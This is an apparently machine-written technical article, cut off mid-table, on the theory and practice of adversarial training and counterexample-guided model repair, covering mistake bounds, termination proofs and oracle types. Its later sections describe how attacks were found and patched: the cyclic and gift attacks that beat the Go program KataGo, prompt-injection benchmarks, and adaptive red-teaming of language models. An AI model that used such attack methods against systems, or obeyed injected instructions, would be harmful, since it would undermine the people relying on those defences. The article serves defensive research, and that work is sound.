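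The 16 billion is only an upper limit. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so the Littlestone dimension may be much lower. In *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) looked for limits that don't depend on the number of weights, for networks in which each neuron outputs only the sign of its weighted sum. Even one such neuron with one input can force unlimited mistakes, because it is a threshold on a line. They therefore assume that no input brings a neuron of the correct network closer than a margin γ to the point where its output switches.

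A margin in the first layer alone makes the number of mistakes finite, but for some networks it is still exponential in the number of inputs. If every neuron has the margin, the limit is roughly

log Y / γ^(4L + 2)

where Y is the number of possible labels and L the number of layers. For three layers and a margin of 0.5, 1/γ^(4L + 2) is 16,384, however many weights the network has. For a margin of 0.1 it is 10¹⁴, over 6,000 times the 16 billion obtained by counting bits. Daniely and colleagues don't know whether the limit has to grow exponentially with depth. They obtain another one, roughly (1.5/γ)^(k + 2), for networks whose output depends on only k directions in the input space. With k = 2 and γ = 0.1, this is about 50,000.

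These limits can be small enough to be useful, but they require strong assumptions. In adversarial training, the correct network would need the margin on every altered input the attacker could produce. Nobody can check this before finding the network.

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows that this has only a small effect on the number of mistakes. The paper considers a rule that generates M tokens in a row, the last of which is the answer. If the class of next-token rules has Littlestone dimension d, a learner that sees only the correct answers makes at most on the order of d log(dM) mistakes. A learner that also sees all the correct intermediate tokens makes at most d mistakes, whatever the value of M. The figure of 16 billion doesn't change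 with length either, because each setting of the weights still gives one answer to each prompt (as long as the model doesn't choose tokens at random).

The form of the feedback can matter more. Red teamers often report that a reply was bad without supplying the right one. Braverman and colleagues prove that for some classes, this kind of feedback can multiply the number of rounds by about k log k, even when the oracle isn't adversarial. Here k is the number of possible answers, which for a chatbot is the number of possible replies.

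*Robust Online Learning* (2026) studies an adversary that chooses the original examples as well as the alterations. It defines a new dimension, similar to Littlestone's, that controls the number of mistakes in this harder setting. It also covers learners that have only prior beliefs about which alterations are allowed. The new dimension could give a more accurate count than the ordinary Littlestone dimension, but someone would still have to calculate it for a real network.

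Even a small dimension would not limit the number of corrections in adversarial training as developers practise it. The theorem of Montasser and colleagues needs a learner with a proven limit on its mistakes. The Perceptron has such a limit for a single neuron, but none of these results provides one for gradient descent on a deep network. Gradient training is also not a consistent learner, so the oracle can return the same input more than once, and each repeat uses a round without ruling out any new candidates.

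## Continuous parameters: where termination is proved and disproved

When the weights are real numbers, counting candidates does not guarantee termination, because infinitely many candidates can remain after any number of corrections. Boetius and colleagues prove that their repair loop still terminates for some such models and give examples in which it runs forever. The learner minimises the performance measure J while keeping the score f at zero or more on every listed counterexample. In all but one of their results, the verifier returns the worst violation, the input with the lowest score.

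### Models whose worst inputs are corners

Theorem 4.3 covers models whose score is linear in the input, meaning it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Linear regression is an example. The allowed inputs must fill a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as a box.

Suppose a model predicts a speed θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ that must never exceed 30, where x₁ ranges from 0 to 10 and x₂ from 0 to 4. Whatever the weights, one of the four corners of this rectangle gives the highest speed. Once a corner is on the list of counterexamples, every later candidate stays within the limit there. So if a candidate's worst corner is already listed, the candidate stays within the limit everywhere and the loop stops. The loop therefore needs at most four corrections.

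The theorem doesn't restrict J or how the weights enter the model, so it also covers deep linear networks, which multiply several layers of weights together but are still linear in the input. However, a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, or about 10²³⁶ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. With a single input, the box has only two corners, so developers can impose both constraints at the start and skip the loop. Boetius and colleagues' exact method for repairing regression models works this way.

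Theorem 4.4 extends the result to single neurons on a box. A neuron applies a fixed function to the weighted sum of its inputs. Two common choices are ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. With either function, as one input rises and the others stay fixed, the output either never decreases or never increases.

This again leads to a corner. From any worst input, we can move x₁ to whichever end of its range doesn't raise the score, then do the same with x₂, and so on. The score never rises, so the final corner is also a worst input. The theorem assumes that the verifier returns such a corner when several inputs tie. Ties are common with ReLU because its output is zero over a whole region, but this procedure always finds a suitable corner.

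### Networks with bounded inputs

The argument can fail with just two ReLU neurons. If one computes x − θ and the other θ − x, their outputs add up to |x − θ|, which is lowest at x = θ. The worst input can then lie anywhere in the range, and it moves whenever θ changes, so the verifier may keep finding new ones forever. Boetius and colleagues couldn't determine whether the loop always stops for networks with bounded inputs. This case matters most in practice because it includes robustness to small changes in an image.

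When the learner may adjust only one weight, a small example shows that the loop can run forever. Let the score be

f = |x − θ| + θ − ½ for x from 0 to 1

and let the learner keep θ as close to zero as it can. (An ordinary ReLU network can compute this score, with θ as the bias of a single neuron.) At θ = 0 the worst input is x = 0, where the score is −½. To pass there, the learner has to raise θ to ¼. The worst input is now x = ¼, with a score of −¼, so the learner moves to ⅜, then to 7/16, and so on. Each correction halves the distance to ½, which is the right answer, but θ never gets there. The example doesn't cover a learner that may change every weight, which is the case Boetius and colleagues left open.

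### Counterexamples that run away

With unbounded inputs, the loop can move steadily away from the answer. Proposition 4.2 establishes this for a small network, and its proof starts from a simpler version with one weight. The learner minimises J = max(0, −θ), subject to

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x

Every θ ≤ −1 is correct, because the second term is then at least 1 for every x. But J is 1 at θ = −1 and 0 for every θ ≥ 0, so the learner chooses −1 only if no θ ≥ 0 fits the list.

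Suppose the learner starts at θ = 0. The verifier returns x = 0, and the learner moves to 1. The run then continues forever, as in the search for a constant greater than every whole number, and the learner never tries −1.

The network in Proposition 4.2 has a second weight, and some runs on it stop, depending on which of several equally good settings the optimiser picks. Gradient training would get stuck at the first counterexample because the score is flat around the worst violations, so the gradient does not indicate which way to change the weights.

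Limiting the weight is enough to end the one-weight run. If θ must lie between −10 and 10, the learner works its way up from 0 to 10, and the counterexample x = 10 then leaves only negative values. The learner moves to −1, and the loop stops after 11 corrections.

### When any counterexample will do

Many verifiers save time by stopping at the first counterexample they find. Proposition 4.5 shows that with such a verifier the loop may never terminate, even for a model to which Theorem 4.3 would otherwise apply.

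The model outputs θ − x for inputs x from 0 to 1. The output must never be negative, and the learner keeps θ as close to zero as possible. The right answer is θ = 1. A verifier that returned the worst violation would return x = 1 in the first round, and one correction would be enough. Now suppose that in round N the verifier returns

x = ½ − 1/(N + 2)

Each of these inputs is a genuine counterexample when the verifier returns it. The learner raises θ just enough to pass on that input, so its next candidate equals the counterexample.

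| Round | Candidate θ | Counterexample x | Violation at x | Worst violation (at x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.083 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 0.050 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 0.033 | 0.700 |
| 1,000 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.000001 | 0.501 |

θ approaches ½ and never passes it. The corrections get smaller and smaller, so developers watching only the reported violations might think the model was nearly right, although its worst error is still above one half.

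The proposition shows only that such a run is possible. It requires the verifier to keep returning counterexamples that barely violate the specification, and Boetius and colleagues saw no such runs in their experiments with verifiers that stop early.

### Ignoring small violations

A tolerance rules out these endless small corrections. Suppose the verifier must return a violation larger than 0.01 whenever one exists, and may ignore smaller ones. The first eight counterexamples in the run above are still allowed, and they bring θ to 0.4. The ninth would violate the specification by only 1/110, so the verifier must return some x above 0.41 instead. Since every correction raises θ by more than 0.01 and θ can't exceed 1, there are fewer than 100 corrections. When the loop stops, θ is at least 0.99, because otherwise x = 1 would violate the specification by more than 0.01.

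The same reasoning works with any number of weights. Suppose there are p weights, forming a point in p-dimensional space that must stay within a ball of radius R. Suppose also that the score at any fixed input changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. Let ε be the tolerance.

1. A rejected candidate has a score below −ε at the counterexample that the verifier returns.
2. The learner is consistent, so every later candidate has a score of at least zero at that same input.
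3. The two scores differ by more than ε, so the two candidates must be more than ε/L apart.
4. This holds for every pair of candidates. Balls of radius ε/(2L) drawn around them therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + ε/(2L).
5. The volume of a ball in p dimensions is proportional to the pth power of its radius. Dividing the volume of the large ball by that of a small one gives the most candidates there can be:

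(1 + 2RL/ε)ᵖ

In the example, θ ranges from 0 to 1, so R is ½, L is 1 and p is 1. With ε = 0.01, the formula allows 101 candidates, close to the direct count. At this tolerance, the example that approached ½ by halving the distance stops after six corrections. The argument also holds for nonlinear models and for verifiers that don't find the worst violation, so it applies to neural networks with a consistent learner.

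The argument comes from optimisation and is much older than neural network repair. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, use it to design things that must work under every condition in a given range. Their method is the same loop as counterexample-guided repair, with designs in place of networks and conditions in place of inputs. They call it a cutting-set method because each added condition cuts away some of the remaining designs. (Their printed bound has RL/ε where the formula above has 2RL/ε, because their volume calculation uses a ball's diameter as its radius.) They assume convexity, which rules out misleading local minima, but they need it only to make each redesign tractable. The limit on the number of rounds doesn't depend on it.

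### Getting an exact guarantee back

A run with a tolerance proves only that no violation is larger than ε. To prove the original specification, developers can require the learner to score at least ε on every listed input, while the verifier still looks for any score below zero. A rejected candidate and a later one still differ by more than ε at the counterexample, so the same bound holds, but the loop now stops only when there are no violations.

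In the example, the learner responds to x = 1/6 with θ = 0.177 instead of 0.167. Each correction still raises θ by more than 0.01, and the loop stops with θ between 1 and 1.01. The guarantee is exact, and J is at most 0.01 higher than necessary.

The tightened problem may have no solution even when the original does. If θ could not exceed 1, the counterexample x = 1 would require θ to reach 1.01, and the loop would end with no candidate left, although θ = 1 is correct. The developers would learn only that no model meets the specification by a margin of ε.

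For convex problems, Mutapcic and Boyd suggest another remedy: mixing the final candidate with a design known to meet every requirement by some margin. Suppose the loop stops at θ = 0.99, and developers know that θ = 2 passes with a margin of 1. Mixing about 99 per cent of the first with 1 per cent of the second gives θ = 1, which is correct. This generally fails for neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their outputs.

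Real solvers make numerical errors, so one tolerance isn't enough. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) uses three, with δ′ < ε < δ. The solver looks for violations of at least ε but may be wrong by up to δ′. Since δ′ is smaller than ε, anything it returns is a real violation. If it finds nothing, no violation is larger than ε, so none is as large as δ. Without the margin ε, the solver could return false counterexamples that rule nothing out, and the procedure could then accept a wrong answer.

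Kong and colleagues also change the learner, which now keeps a box of possible parameter values instead of proposing one candidate at a time. It shrinks the box with each counterexample and splits it in two when shrinking makes no more progress. The procedure always ends, either with a proof that the exact problem has no solution or with parameters that satisfy it to within δ. When both answers are true, it may give either. In one test with δ set to 0.05, it took 44 seconds to find the three coefficients of a function proving that a pendulum with friction settles down.

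### What the exponent means

Three coefficients are very few, and the bound on the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of weights. If 2RL/ε is 100, the bound is 101 for one weight, 10,201 for two and about 10²⁰ for ten. For a network with a million weights, the bound has about two million digits, so it is no more useful than counting the possible settings of the weights. Making the tolerance ten times finer multiplies the bound by almost 10ᵖ. L can also be large in a deep network, because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones.

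Actual runs can be far shorter than the bound. Mutapcic and Boyd designed an array of 40 antennas that had to reject signals from unwanted directions even if each antenna was slightly out of place. The design had 80 adjustable numbers, so the bound would exceed 10³⁸ even if 2RL/ε were only 2. The method finished in 20 rounds and had a very good design after 10. They report that the number of rounds is typically "vastly smaller" than the bound. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from convex problems with a near-exact search for the worst case.

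The exponent is more than a weakness of the proof. *Complexity of Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* (Lan, 2019) uses the same spacing argument for Kelley's cutting-plane method, which replaces a convex function with a growing list of linear constraints, and gets a bound that is also exponential in the number of variables. Lan notes, citing Yurii Nesterov, that this bound doesn't seem improvable in general.

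A different learner can avoid the exponent if the parameters that fit the list always form a convex set. A learner that minimises J tends to propose a point at the edge of this set, where a counterexample may remove only a small part of it. If the learner instead proposes a point near the centre, as the ellipsoid method does, each counterexample removes a substantial share. In the example with θ − x, a learner that always proposed the midpoint of the remaining interval would start at ½, and each counterexample would remove at least half of that interval. At most six corrections would bring the worst violation below 0.01, compared with up to 99 for the original learner. In general, though, the final candidate no longer has the lowest possible J.

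*Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018) proves a bound of this kind for functions that certify that a controller can steer a machine to a chosen state. Each function is a weighted sum of r fixed terms. A demonstrator supplies a suitable control action at every counterexample, and this makes each constraint linear in the weights. The learner proposes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set, and each counterexample reduces the volume of that ellipsoid to at most 8/9 of what it was. If the weights start in a range Δ and the search stops once no ball of radius δ would fit in the remaining set, the number of rounds is at most

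r × ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8)

With 50 weights and Δ/δ = 10,000, this is about 3,900, and doubling the number of weights only doubles it. *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (2022) adapts the idea to functions made of several linear pieces. Its algorithm searches a tree in which every node has its own convex set of coefficients, and proposes the centre of one set at a time.

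Learners that minimise J can also have a better guarantee when J is strongly convex, as the squared distance from the old weights is. *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles* (Oustry and Cerulli, 2023) also assumes that the constraints are linear in the parameters and that some choice of parameters satisfies them all by a margin. The verifier must always find a violation at least a fixed fraction as large as the worst one. The smallest violation among the first k candidates is then at most a constant divided by k + 2, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes about ten times as many rounds, however many parameters there are.

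The constant depends on the problem, and Oustry and Cerulli have no efficient way to estimate part of it in advance. If the verifier is guaranteed only to find a counterexample with at least half the worst violation, the constant is four times as large as with a perfect verifier. The verifier in Proposition 4.5 guarantees no fixed fraction, since its counterexamples fail by a sixth of the worst violation, then a tenth, then a fifteenth, and the fraction keeps falling towards zero.

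None of these faster bounds applies to neural networks in general, because the weights that fit a list of counterexamples rarely form a convex set. Gradient training also isn't guaranteed to find such weights, so even the exponential bound may fail. Several systems, including *Fossil 2.0*, train networks as certificates with a verifier in the loop. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes one that certifies that a controller keeps a system within safe states. Its training isn't guaranteed to converge, but if the verifier accepts the network, the certificate holds for every state in the continuous range.

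*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that it is still a challenge to use counterexamples alone to train networks that are easy to verify. It presents certified training as the alternative. A verifier computes an upper bound on the violation anywhere in a small region of inputs, and training changes the weights to reduce that bound. The learner then corrects whole regions at once, though it can still use individual counterexamples as an additional check.

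## Surface patches: how much each counterexample rules out

Training that fixes one counterexample may also correct thousands of related inputs, or hardly any. A surface patch corrects the counterexample and little else. If a learner makes only surface patches, the oracle has to find the failures almost one at a time.

### Measuring a correction

Suppose exactly one candidate in a finite class is right, and N candidates fit every counterexample so far. If N′ of them also fit the next counterexample, it rules out this share of the remaining wrong candidates:

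(N − N′) / (N − 1)

In the earlier example of 1,024 threshold rules on the numbers from 1 to 1,023, one counterexample, showing that 700 should be labelled low, ruled out 700 of the 1,023 wrong rules (68 per cent). Any threshold rule that labels 700 low also labels every smaller number low, so the correction applies to many other inputs.

Now suppose the learner instead uses a table with a separate entry, high or low, for each input. The same counterexample still rules out half of the possible tables, but the correction changes only entry 700. There are 2¹⁰²³ possible tables, and the learner may need 1,023 corrections to find the right one. The Littlestone dimension, which counts the mistakes an adversary can still force, falls from 10 to 8 for the thresholds but only from 1,023 to 1,022 for the tables. How much a counterexample helps therefore depends on how the learner generalises from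 it.

### One positive input in a hundred

How much a counterexample rules out also depends on which one the oracle returns. Braverman and colleagues illustrate this with the singleton class, in which every rule labels one input positive and all others negative. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the target's positive input is 7, and the learner proposes 3. The proposal is wrong on only two inputs, labeling 3 positive and 7 negative.

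If the oracle returns 7, the learner has its answer and can rule out all 99 wrong candidates, but if it returns 3, the learner can rule out only the candidate it has just tried. A hostile oracle always returns the less informative failure, so with n inputs it can force n − 1 corrections. An oracle that picks at random between the two failures reveals the answer with probability 1/2 each time, so the learner needs at most two corrections on average, however large n is.

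The learner could defeat even the hostile oracle if it were allowed to go outside its class and propose that no input is positive, because the only possible counterexample would be the positive input. Braverman and colleagues give several reasons for restricting the learner to proposals in its class. Developers usually update a model by changing the weights of a fixed architecture, and combining many models would take more computation per query. Models in a familiar class can also be easier to interpret.

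An answer from outside the class may not even make sense. Suppose the candidates are the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so a majority vote on each pair produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

### Symmetric oracles

The hostile oracle's answer depends on which of the two rules is the learner's. With 3 as the proposal and 7 as the target it returns 3, but with the roles exchanged it returns 7. Braverman and colleagues call an oracle symmetric if exchanging the proposal h and the target c makes no difference to the counterexample it returns, or to the probabilities if it chooses at random:

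CE(h, c | history) = CE(c, h | history)

The random oracle is symmetric, and so is an oracle that goes through a fixed list of inputs and returns the first one on which the two rules disagree.

For a finite class with Littlestone dimension d, Braverman and colleagues prove that a learner can stay within the class and still finish in at most 2d + 1 rounds on average against any symmetric oracle. The last of these rounds is the one in which the oracle accepts. They also show that for every class, some symmetric oracle forces at least d/2 rounds on average. The upper limit follows in five steps:

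1. Take two surviving rules h and c and an input x on which they disagree. As with the Standard Optimal Algorithm, the survivors that agree with h at x and those that agree with c at x can't both have dimension d.
2. A symmetric oracle is equally likely to return x whichever rule is the target. So the chance that the dimension stays the same when c is the target, plus the chance that it stays the same when h is, comes to at most 1.
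3. If the learner knew the probability of each target, it could draw its proposal with the same probabilities. The dimension would then stay the same at most half the time.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem turns this into a single way of drawing proposals that does equally well against every target.
5. Each correction therefore lowers the dimension with probability at least 1/2, so each of the d steps down takes at most two corrections on average.

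The singleton class has dimension 1, so the limit is three rounds, consisting of two corrections and an acceptance. To draw its proposals this way, the learner has to know how the oracle chooses counterexamples. Braverman and colleagues leave relaxing that assumption as an open problem.

The theorem also needs a finite class. Suppose the positive input can be any whole number from 1 upwards, and a random oracle gives each number n a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the learner proposes 1 and the target is 20, the oracle is more than 500,000 times as likely to return 1 as 20. Whatever order the learner tries the numbers in, some target is large enough that the random oracle behaves like the hostile one. According to *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023), by Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, if the target is random too, the number of rounds needed to finish with a given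 probability has a limit that depends only on that probability and the dimension.

A counterexample also rules out fewer candidates if it comes without the right answer. Suppose an input has 101 possible answers, each given by the same number of surviving candidates. A counterexample with the right answer rules out 100 in every 101 candidates. If the learner is told only that its answer was wrong, it can rule out just one in 101. This is why such feedback can multiply the number of rounds by about k log k when there are k possible answers. With two possible answers, the learner can rule out just as many candidates either way, since knowing that one answer is wrong gives the other.

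### Which kind of oracle an attacker resembles

A fixed set of tests, run in a fixed order until one fails, is a symmetric oracle. Complaints from ordinary users come close to being one if those users would have made the same requests of any model.

A red team that looks only for harmful replies isn't symmetric, because it reports only requests that the model answers but should refuse. If the proposal and the target were swapped, the model would refuse those same requests when it should answer them, and this red team would never report them. The hostile oracle for singletons is one-sided in the same way, since it reports only inputs that the learner wrongly labels positive. Developers can make their oracle more symmetric by also testing for needless refusals and drawing at random from both kinds of failure.

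Attackers that adapt to the current model also depart from symmetry, because they choose attacks that work on that model. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Whenever developers retrained a detector on these injections, the benchmark would run its search again on the new detector.

A real attacker wants to succeed, whereas the hostile oracle in the theory picks the counterexample that teaches the learner least. They choose much the same attacks when the easiest new attack is a slight variation on the old one. Real attackers are therefore probably most like the hostile oracle when the learner generalises badly, because slight variations then keep working. The strongest defences in *AutoDojo* avoid the problem by restricting where the inputs to an agent's tools may come from, so they don't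 have to recognise hostile text.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Nobody can count the surviving candidates for a large neural network, but researchers can check whether a correction also stops related attacks. They have done this most thoroughly for Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups they completely surround. The rules determine who has won, so the specification isn't in doubt. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its playing strength depends partly on the amount of search per move, counted in visits, and it is already superhuman at 64 visits.

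In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This cyclic attack won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent even at 10 million. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who can capture the small group before it captures the ring.

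Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this attack and trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows the main results. Its last column gives the attacker's training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of the defender's.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins (%) | Attacker's compute (%) |
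|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| After nine rounds of retraining | ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
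| After nine rounds of retraining | separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

### Training on positions from the attack

KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself. From December 2022, its developer started 0.08 per cent of these games from positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found other versions of the attack. According to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network of May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games without search. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network with 4,096 visits of search.

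By December 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues still found another version of the cyclic attack that worked, along with a different kind of attack, called the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, apparently playing as if it could take one back. The rules forbid repeating an earlier whole-board position, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. The gift attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, though it did less well when KataGo searched more.

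In February 2024, the developer added positions from both new attacks to the training. By May, the cyclic attack's win rate had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's had dropped from 91 per cent to zero at 512 visits. Anyone who tested only these two attacks would have thought the problem was almost solved.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, using the equivalent of 293 days on a single V100 graphics processor. It won 75 per cent of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. It also won 35 per cent of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27 per cent won by the attacker trained specifically against that network. The weakness it used therefore existed before the February correction, which had stopped the two known attacks but not this one.

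### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues started again from the 2022 network and ran the loop themselves. In each round they trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest attacker levelled off. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the new network. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attacker took 5,114.

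KataGo soon learned to beat each attacker it trained against in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the ninth-round attacker, which the final network had not trained against, won 59 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had no access to the networks from the earlier rounds. These won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made successful attacks harder to find when KataGo searched deeply. They had also weakened its ordinary play somewhat, since the undefended 2022 network beat the final one in 66 per cent of games with both at 4,096 visits.

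These attackers all used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. To a human player they are the same trick, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what KataGo learned about one version didn't carry over smoothly to the next.

### A different architecture

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this might fail on large rings. To test the idea, Tseng and colleagues used 563 GPU-days to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

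The original adversary hadn't been trained against this transformer, but it won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The attacker's compute looks large in the table because the transformer's own training was short and the figure includes the original adversary's training. The retraining alone took about 409 GPU-days.

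The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and reasoning is unlikely to explore unusual positions, so training may never expose that its way of judging groups fails on rings. The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect KataGo fully. The obstacle is that finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

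In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tried a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They played 720 games against the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary's success rate was 70.4 per cent against a purely convolutional network and 23.9 per cent against the mixed one. The mixed network did much better against this known attack, but they didn't train a new attacker against it, and every defence in the earlier study failed that test.

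Both their networks learned from a million games between strong human players. The convolutional network still failed on most of the rings, which suggests that self-play isn't the only cause either. The evidence is limited because the networks were small and rings may be as rare in human games as in self-play.

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the new networks give significantly stronger analysis. But better ordinary play is weak evidence of resistance to attack, because KataGo was already superhuman when the cyclic attack first beat it.

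### Telling a patch from a general correction

Developers can look for surface patches by sorting the known attacks into families, training on some and testing on the rest. If the model also improves on the families left out, the correction has carried over, though how far depends on how much the families differ. A test on rings of a new size wouldn't have revealed the gift attack, which belonged to no known family until an attacker found it. A defence can also do well on held-out attacks by making the model less useful. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several rival defences stopped almost all the attacks in some held-out families, but often made the model worse at the user's own task.

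Training a fresh attacker against the corrected model can expose failures that nobody had thought to list, as it did with KataGo. But a fresh attacker may fail only because its training got stuck. In three of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues' attackers did poorly against the current network once it used 16 or more visits, yet the ninth-round attacker later beat all three networks. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, so anyone who had stopped it early would have concluded that KataGo was safe.

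Chance also affects which failures an attacker finds. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes an automated search for exploits in the ice hockey video game NHL26. Two runs that differed only in their random seed found mostly similar strategies, but in a different order, and each found some that the other missed. So a fix may have failed even if a later search doesn't find the exploit again, and testers have to try the old exploit themselves.

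*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) examines a further risk of training an attacker alongside the model. The attacker is rewarded only for success, not variety, so it may settle on a few kinds of attack. Its success rate can then fall because the model has learned to block those few. Running several attackers from different starting points reduces this risk, but they are still falsifiers.

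A third test measures how much effort each successful attack takes. This effort should rise from round to round if corrections are general, but stay low if they are surface patches, because a slight variation on an old attack should then be enough. Tseng and colleagues define a program's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that beats it at a given rate. Researchers can find only an upper limit on this figure, because there may be a way to train the attacker with less compute.

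The measured compute needed to train an attacker also depends heavily on luck and method. The cyclic attacker for KataGo's December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days of additional training, while the more successful one for the May 2024 network took only 293. Tseng and colleagues attribute this difference to the training schedule and chance, and don't think the later network was easier to beat. In their nine-round experiment, the attacker's training rose from 273 GPU-days in the third round to 1,195 in the fourth, but they suspect a better schedule would have saved 420 of the fourth round's GPU-days. Some later rounds used less compute because the team stopped training the attacker sooner.

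A measure of the attacker's effort must also include failed attacks. In the prompt-injection paper, successful attacks on one model took a median of 19 iterations against the new defence and 11 against a rival, but these figures leave out the attacks that never succeeded. Suppose 10 attacks succeed after 5 attempts each, and the attacker abandons another 90 after 50 attempts each. The median for the successes is 5 attempts, but the attacker has made 4,550 in all, or 455 per success. A patch that blocked only the quickest attacks would also raise the median, even though the slower ones still worked as well as before.

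## Cycling, and what the learner must remember

In the KataGo experiment, new attacks kept working but the old ones stopped, whereas in a cycling run the old failures come back. The latest attack succeeds in both cases, so developers who look only at that attack can't tell the two apart. They can test each new model on the old attacks, and they can also save versions of the attacker and defender during training and play every saved attacker against every saved defender. *GPT-Red* did the latter and found that later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every saved defender, which suggests progress rather than cycling.

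### Two attacks and one block

Suppose an attacker has two attacks, A and B, and the learner can block only one at a time. If the learner responds only to the latest attack, it blocks A, meets B, blocks B, meets A again, and alternates forever. Each correction stops the attack that prompted it but leaves the other one working.

A consistent learner keeps both attacks on its list. No candidate blocks both, so after two counterexamples the loop ends with a proof that the problem is unrealisable. In the earlier example of the chatbot and the chlorine questions, keeping both counterexamples would have led to a model that answered both questions properly. Developers therefore can't tell from cycling alone whether a solution exists.

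If no single model is enough, the defender can choose one at random. A defender who tosses a fair coin before each attack blocks half the attacks on average, whatever the attacker does, as long as the attacker can't see the result first. An attacker who picks A or B by a coin toss likewise succeeds half the time, whatever the defender does. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

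If one attack does more damage, the defender should block it more often. Suppose A does three units of damage and B does one. The defender should block A three-quarters of the time and B the rest of the time. Either attack then does 0.75 units of damage on average, whereas a defender who always blocked A would take one unit from B every time.

But randomising abandons the original goal, because it still violates a specification that forbids every failure. An attacker who can try again gets through within five attempts about 97 per cent of the time.

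### A classifier that keeps reversing itself

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training can alternate forever even when a single stable classifier exists. The paper's classifier assigns inputs to class +1 or −1 based on a weighted sum of their features. Feature i has an average of μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1, and the features are independent within each class. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then move its average to zero or beyond.

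The most damaging attack on a classifier with weights w shifts each feature by the full amount against its weight:

δ = −yε · sign(w)

where y is the correct class. Take a feature with μ = 0.01, and let ε be 0.02.

| Round | Current weight | Average in class +1 under attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 | negative |
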